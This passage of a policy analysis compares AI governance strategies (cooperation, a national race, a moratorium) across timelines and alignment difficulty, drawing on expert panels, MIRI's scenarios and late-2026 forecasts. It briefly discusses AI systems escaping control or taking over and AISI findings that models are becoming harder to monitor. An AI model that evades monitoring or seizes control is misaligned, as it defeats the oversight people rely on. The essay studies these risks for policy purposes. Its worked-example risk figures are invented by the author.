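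The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by expected severity. All the experts could choose from the full list of concerns, but they rated severity only for risks they knew about.

The panel's results help only indirectly with ranking policies. In the panel's estimates, mitigation lowered the four risks in the table by between 39 and 58 percent, far more than the 21 percent that binding rules removed in the earlier worked example. But the organisers left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing system. They also did not ask which measures would work or how feasible they were. The large fall for competition between developers could mean that experts think this risk is easy to reduce, but the study's results can't confirm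 this.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of its own project, nevertheless concludes that voluntary action is insufficient and that AI needs rules and people to enforce them. Its argument from competitive pressure is reasonable and fits the experts' view that general-purpose AI developers and governments bear most of the responsibility for addressing the risks. But the 272 experts did not vote for binding rules over voluntary standards, so they can't be counted as disagreeing with RAND's panel.

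The panels are not fully independent either. The larger study's co-authors, many of whom served on its panel, include Elie Alhajjar, who also co-authored RAND's study, and The Anh Han, who worked on the race models. The field is also small, and the same arguments circulate within it.

Ratings of risk are more useful for finding neglected problems. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the panel's ratings with the risks and sectors that US federal documents cover. A sector that worries experts but that those documents hardly mention deserves a closer look, whichever strategy a government then chooses.

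### Whether to drop a policy that experts call infeasible

Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on the more promising measures that do not need the federal government, which is sensible advice for someone who needs results within a year. Drawing on interviews and five tabletop exercises, RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* describes what businesses and civil society can do under existing law, such as managing technical risks and using market pressure to reward safety.

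AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* goes further and argues that incentives are more than a second-best substitute for regulation. It claims that they work "with the grain of deregulatory attitudes" and that the argument for them grows stronger as the AI race intensifies. The essay also points out that even a willing legislature might not know what to require. That is a good reason to delay detailed technical standards, but a much weaker objection to compulsory incident reports, which would help legislators learn what to require.

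Following feasibility ratings is risky because they can be self-fulfilling. An expert who calls a law infeasible is mostly predicting what legislators, companies and voters will do. If advisers therefore stop recommending the law, legislators hear less about it and the prediction comes true. Elections can also change the ratings, and a panel that met after the November 2026 midterms might well be more optimistic about Congress than RAND's was.

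Whether to give up on a policy should therefore depend on why experts doubt it. If nobody knows how to carry it out, campaigners should probably support research before they ask for a law. If experts think the policy would work but lacks the votes to pass, a low rating is a reason to campaign, provided the campaign has a realistic chance of winning enough votes.

Compulsory audits before deployment fit that description fairly well. The specialists surveyed in 2024 thought outside audits were effective and technically feasible, and several bills in Congress in 2026 provide for independent evaluators. Mandatory safety standards are a harder case, because the technical doubts are as serious as the political ones. The events of June 2026 showed that an American government would impose restrictions on developers, so campaigners can now do more good by pressing for published criteria and a right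 of appeal.

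## How the ranking changes with timelines and alignment difficulty

Two experts can agree about politics and still rank policies differently because one expects AI to match human workers within two years and the other within thirty. Ranking by scenario separates such estimates from the rest of the argument. An analyst compares the same strategies under different assumptions about what is still unknown, and works out which strategy ranks first in each case. The unknowns that have received the most attention are timelines and alignment difficulty.

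### Three strategies on a grid

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, December 2024) compares three ways of governing transformative AI. It defines transformative AI as AI that could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

- **Cooperative development:** governments regulate developers and work together internationally to keep the careful ones ahead. Those developers use AI to build defences, for instance against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, before dangerous systems spread.
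- **Strategic advantage:** the United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned transformative AI first. It then uses its lead to stop others from building or misusing dangerous systems.
- **Global moratorium:** states jointly halt development above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling chips and large training runs, until they have good safeguards.

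The essay judges these strategies by how well they meet four aims, in this order:

1. Avoid human extinction and permanent futures in which suffering outweighs flourishing.
2. Avoid getting stuck with a society much worse than today's liberal democracies, such as a surveillance state whose citizens still have lives worth living.
3. Avoid locking in any values unnecessarily, even good ones.
4. Leave room for continued moral and political progress.

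The race ranks higher if preventing extinction matters more than avoiding dictatorship, because a national project that prevented extinction but ended in a tolerable dictatorship would still achieve the more important aim. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction would rank the race lower.

Alignment difficulty is rated on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as inspecting a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, they need a fundamentally new approach, or the problem has no solution. The table shows which strategy SammyDMartin and colleagues prefer in each case.

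| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment (1–3) | Moderate (4–7) | Very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely short (arrival by about 2027) | Moratorium, less clearly | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Short (under 5 years) | Race | Race or moratorium | Moratorium |
| Medium (5–20 years) | Cooperation | Cooperation under strict rules; perhaps the race at levels 5–6 | Moratorium, especially under 10 years |
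| Long (over 20 years) | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

Cooperation needs time because a whole society has to adopt a defence, even against a single attacker. If there are decades left, researchers may find a safer kind of AI, and campaigners can save their political capital for when a halt matters more. A race suits short timelines because a single project can act quickly and keep dangerous systems out of circulation, but it works only if the project can control what it builds. When alignment is very hard, the essay calls progress a "suicide race", since the winner loses control too. On extremely short timelines, a moratorium makes sense even if alignment is easy, because society would have almost no time to prepare for misuse and war.

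A strategy can itself change the timeline, which makes the grid harder to use. Suppose a government expects transformative AI in eight years and starts a national race that shortens that to four. The race moves it from a row where cooperation mostly ranks first to one where racing looks justified. A moratorium has the opposite effect.

### What the grid assumes about politics

SammyDMartin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, so the grid is comparable to the "once enacted" column of the earlier worked example, where the ban ranked first.

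They rank the strategies separately on feasibility, meaning how likely advocates are to persuade governments to adopt them. Cooperation comes first, the race second and the moratorium last. In 2024, reporting rules and government safety institutes already supported cooperation, and the race had subsidies for chip factories and growing interest in Congress. The moratorium had some public support but no laws. This order still looks right two years later, since three US states have passed frontier AI laws and the bills to ban superintelligence are unlikely to pass.

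Low feasibility is a bigger problem for a moratorium than for most policies. If a halt slows the most careful developers but not others, it uses up the lead that both cooperation and racing depend on. SammyDMartin and colleagues think a failed moratorium could be much worse than none.

### Switching later

A government that chooses wrongly may be able to change course, depending on where it starts.

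| Starting strategy | Switch to cooperation | Switch to the race | Switch to a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | – | Possible | Possible, by tightening existing controls |
| Race | Very difficult | – | Very difficult |
| Moratorium | Feasible, with a risk of a sudden surge | Apparently infeasible | – |

Arms races are hard to leave because each side has learned to distrust the other, so the essay suggests that anyone unsure which case applies should cooperate by default.

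That advice holds only for a limited time, because the irreversible pathways Barnett describes, such as better algorithms and published models, could make a halt impossible while governments are still cooperating. Cooperation keeps a halt possible only if governments also prepare to carry one out.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* presents a slightly more hopeful view of leaving a race. If a national project absorbed every American developer, a president would have only one organisation to stop, and that organisation could switch to designing technology to enforce a halt. This would make an American pause easier but do little to convince China that the pause was real.

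### How the three strategies fit bans, coercion and engagement

The moratorium is a temporary ban, and it would need coercion against states that refused to join. Cooperative development combines engagement with binding rules. In favourable conditions, voluntary commitments and liability might be enough, but if alignment is harder, governments would need to make testing compulsory and be more closely involved.

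The race has no real counterpart. It involves coercing rivals, through export controls and possibly cyberattacks, and perhaps nationalising companies at home. But its purpose is to build the technology, whereas the coercion described earlier is meant to make developers and states more careful.

Because of this mismatch, "cooperation" in the grid does not imply a preference for engagement over coercion. A licensing law with heavy fines also counts as cooperative development, and the grid can't be used to choose between that law and a voluntary code. It also leaves out permanent bans and single-country bans, such as those in the Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's draft.

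### MIRI's four futures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* reaches a much firmer conclusion. It rates four possible futures on four dangers, including "lock-in", where the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
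| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An off switch is the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. MIRI's *Summary*, from April 2026, argues that governments could build one without agreeing about how dangerous AI is, since people with different fears would want to be able to stop it. Governments could then impose a short pause followed by a long moratorium, either after a disaster or before one.

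MIRI reaches its conclusion mostly by rejecting the other scenarios. It argues that light-touch regulation leaves companies racing each other with weak security and does nothing to prevent loss of control. Threats of sabotage might slow everyone down, but they could lead to war, and a state might still build a dangerous system for economic reasons. In MIRI's view, only a halt gives researchers the time they need, which may be decades.

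The national project gets the most detailed criticism. The paper lists seven ways it could fail:

- The United States loses its lead.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- The project provokes a war.
- Progress stalls for lack of chips or because AI research automates badly.
- The system is misaligned.
- Superintelligence turns out not to give a decisive advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence still works.
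- The government abuses its power or can't bring itself to use it.

If the seven failures were independent and the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each, it would have a 48 percent chance of avoiding them all. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need about a 98.5 percent chance on each. This calculation overstates the risk of catastrophe, because a project that ran out of chips would fail without hurting anyone, but it shows how much has to go right. MIRI adds that a government that won might still lose power to the AI systems.

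The halt rates worst on lock-in. By 2026 MIRI considered the risk of lock-in relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, but more severe if one country imposes a halt after winning the race. The order of events may therefore matter as much as the choice of strategy.

### Why the two rankings differ

Most of the disagreement is about timelines and alignment difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* assumes that alignment is hard and that dangerous systems will arrive within years or decades. Those assumptions put MIRI near the right-hand side of the grid, where SammyDMartin and colleagues also favour a moratorium unless timelines are long. They call a moratorium the safest of their three strategies. A reader who accepted MIRI's estimates could reach MIRI's ranking from the grid.

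Four other premises separate the two:

- **Defence.** Cooperative development depends on defensive technology being ready in time. MIRI expects attackers to keep the advantage, especially with biological weapons, so it would fear the spread of powerful AI even if alignment were easy.
- **Politics.** MIRI assumes that enough countries could agree to a halt and enforce it. SammyDMartin and colleagues allow this for the sake of comparison, but consider it the least likely of their strategies.
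- **The winner.** MIRI thinks it hardly matters whether the United States or China builds superintelligence first, because the system will probably be misaligned either way. A supporter of the race must believe that the winner will control the system and use the power better than its rival would.
- **The choices.** None of MIRI's four futures consists of strict rules for developers who continue to build advanced AI. Its light-touch future is a weak version of cooperation, with little government intervention.

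If MIRI's ratings are right, a halt would be safer than leaving decisions to companies. But MIRI does not show that a halt would be safer than combining compulsory tests before internal use with limits on how fast capabilities grow, as in the SAFE AI Act draft. MIRI could reply that no test can yet certify a superintelligence as safe. That is a good reply if alignment is very hard, but not if current methods nearly work.

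MIRI's description of the present is also dated. In April 2026 its paper called the existing situation light-touch, but in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The forced withdrawal supports the paper's prediction that governments would become more involved, but it weakens the case for treating light-touch regulation as the default.

### What the evidence of late 2026 suggests about timelines

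Forecast timelines have shortened quickly this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A larger shift followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and relies largely on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

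In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treated the report as their most important new evidence. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now think an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their definition requires it to beat top experts, so AI that could merely replace an ordinary remote worker might come sooner.

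In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and notes that many sceptics remain. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

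Past forecasts give some reason to take the shorter estimates seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who have just been surprised may overcorrect.

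On the grid, Lifland and colleagues' forecast belongs in the top row, Patel's in the row for under five years, and Erdil's in the row for 5 to 20 years. The essay appeared two or three years before 2027, so a reader today should probably apply the top row to any arrival before about 2030, which would include part of the range Patel allows.

A government may also struggle to tell which row describes its situation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

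### What it suggests about alignment

Nobody can measure alignment difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. The closest evidence is about oversight, which developers depend on when alignment is imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release to see whether a monitor would catch them misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the institute, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and one incident happened during the institute's own tests.

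This makes it hard to be confident in the "easy" column, but it doesn't show that alignment is very hard, because a model can be harder to monitor and still have the goals its developers intended. In October, METR judged that catastrophic risk was low mainly because models were not capable enough. That judgement is also compatible with alignment being either moderately or very hard.

The findings weaken the case for a race when alignment is moderately difficult. A national project then has to notice quickly when its experimental techniques are failing, and it is more likely to miss these failures if its monitors are getting worse.

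The evidence gives most support to the cells with short timelines and moderate or very hard alignment, where the moratorium leads or competes closely with the race. The same evidence suggests a moratorium would be harder to achieve. Under MIRI's draft treaty, registering existing chips alone would take governments months, and some of the monitoring technology may be years away. If the superhuman researcher arrives in mid-2027, a treaty may come too late. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. A pause among a few companies could begin within days, though it would last only as long as the companies trusted one another.

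Readers with other estimates should rank the strategies differently:

- Someone who accepts Erdil's date and expects moderate difficulty should favour cooperation under strict rules.
- Someone who expects transformative AI in four years and is confident that alignment is easy has the best case for a race, provided they also expect their side to win and to use its power well.
- Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible and expects transformative AI within ten years should favour a moratorium, however unlikely it is to pass.
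- Someone who expects to wait thirty years should favour cooperation at any level of difficulty, according to the grid.

### A case spread over several cells

Few people are certain enough about timelines and alignment difficulty to plan for only one combination of the two. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't.

Suppose a reader sees a 60 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within 5 years and a 40 percent chance that it arrives in 5 to 20 years. The reader also gives a 30 percent chance that alignment is easy, 50 percent that it is moderately difficult and 20 percent that it is very hard, and treats timelines and difficulty as independent. The table shows invented chances of catastrophe under each strategy if governments carry it out as planned. These numbers roughly follow the preferences in the grid.

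| Case | Probability of the case | Risk with cooperation | Risk with the race | Risk with a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years, easy | 18% | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Under 5 years, moderate | 30% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Under 5 years, very hard | 12% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| 5–20 years, easy | 12% | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| 5–20 years, moderate | 20% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| 5–20 years, very hard | 8% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
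| **Weighted average** | | **30.4%** | **33.9%** | **22.2%** |

The race is the best strategy in cases with a combined probability of 48 percent, including the most likely case. The moratorium is best in cases that total only 20 percent. But the moratorium has the lowest average risk and the race the highest, because the race does so badly when alignment is very hard. Choosing a strategy based only on the most likely case would therefore be a serious mistake here.

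The moratorium's entire lead comes from the cases in which alignment is very hard. If the reader ruled those cases out and scaled up the other probabilities to total 100 percent, all three strategies would carry a risk of about 21 percent. Even people who agree that very hard alignment is unlikely therefore have reason to debate whether its probability is 20 percent or almost zero.

The moratorium might also fail. If a failed attempt left a 45 percent risk of catastrophe, a moratorium would need a 64 percent chance of success to beat cooperation. If the world could instead return to cooperation after a failed attempt with no added risk, any chance of success would justify trying. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the attempt would slow careful developers more than reckless ones.

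Finally, the reader could start with cooperation and switch after finding out which case applies. Choosing the best strategy in every case would reduce the risk to 18.5 percent, which is lower than the risk from starting with a moratorium. But if the answer came too late, the risk would be cooperation's 30.4 percent. Starting with cooperation is therefore better than starting with a moratorium only if the chance of learning the answer and switching in time is above about 69 percent. Assuming a chance that high may be reasonable for someone who expects transformative AI in 2040, but it is very optimistic for someone who expects it in 2027.
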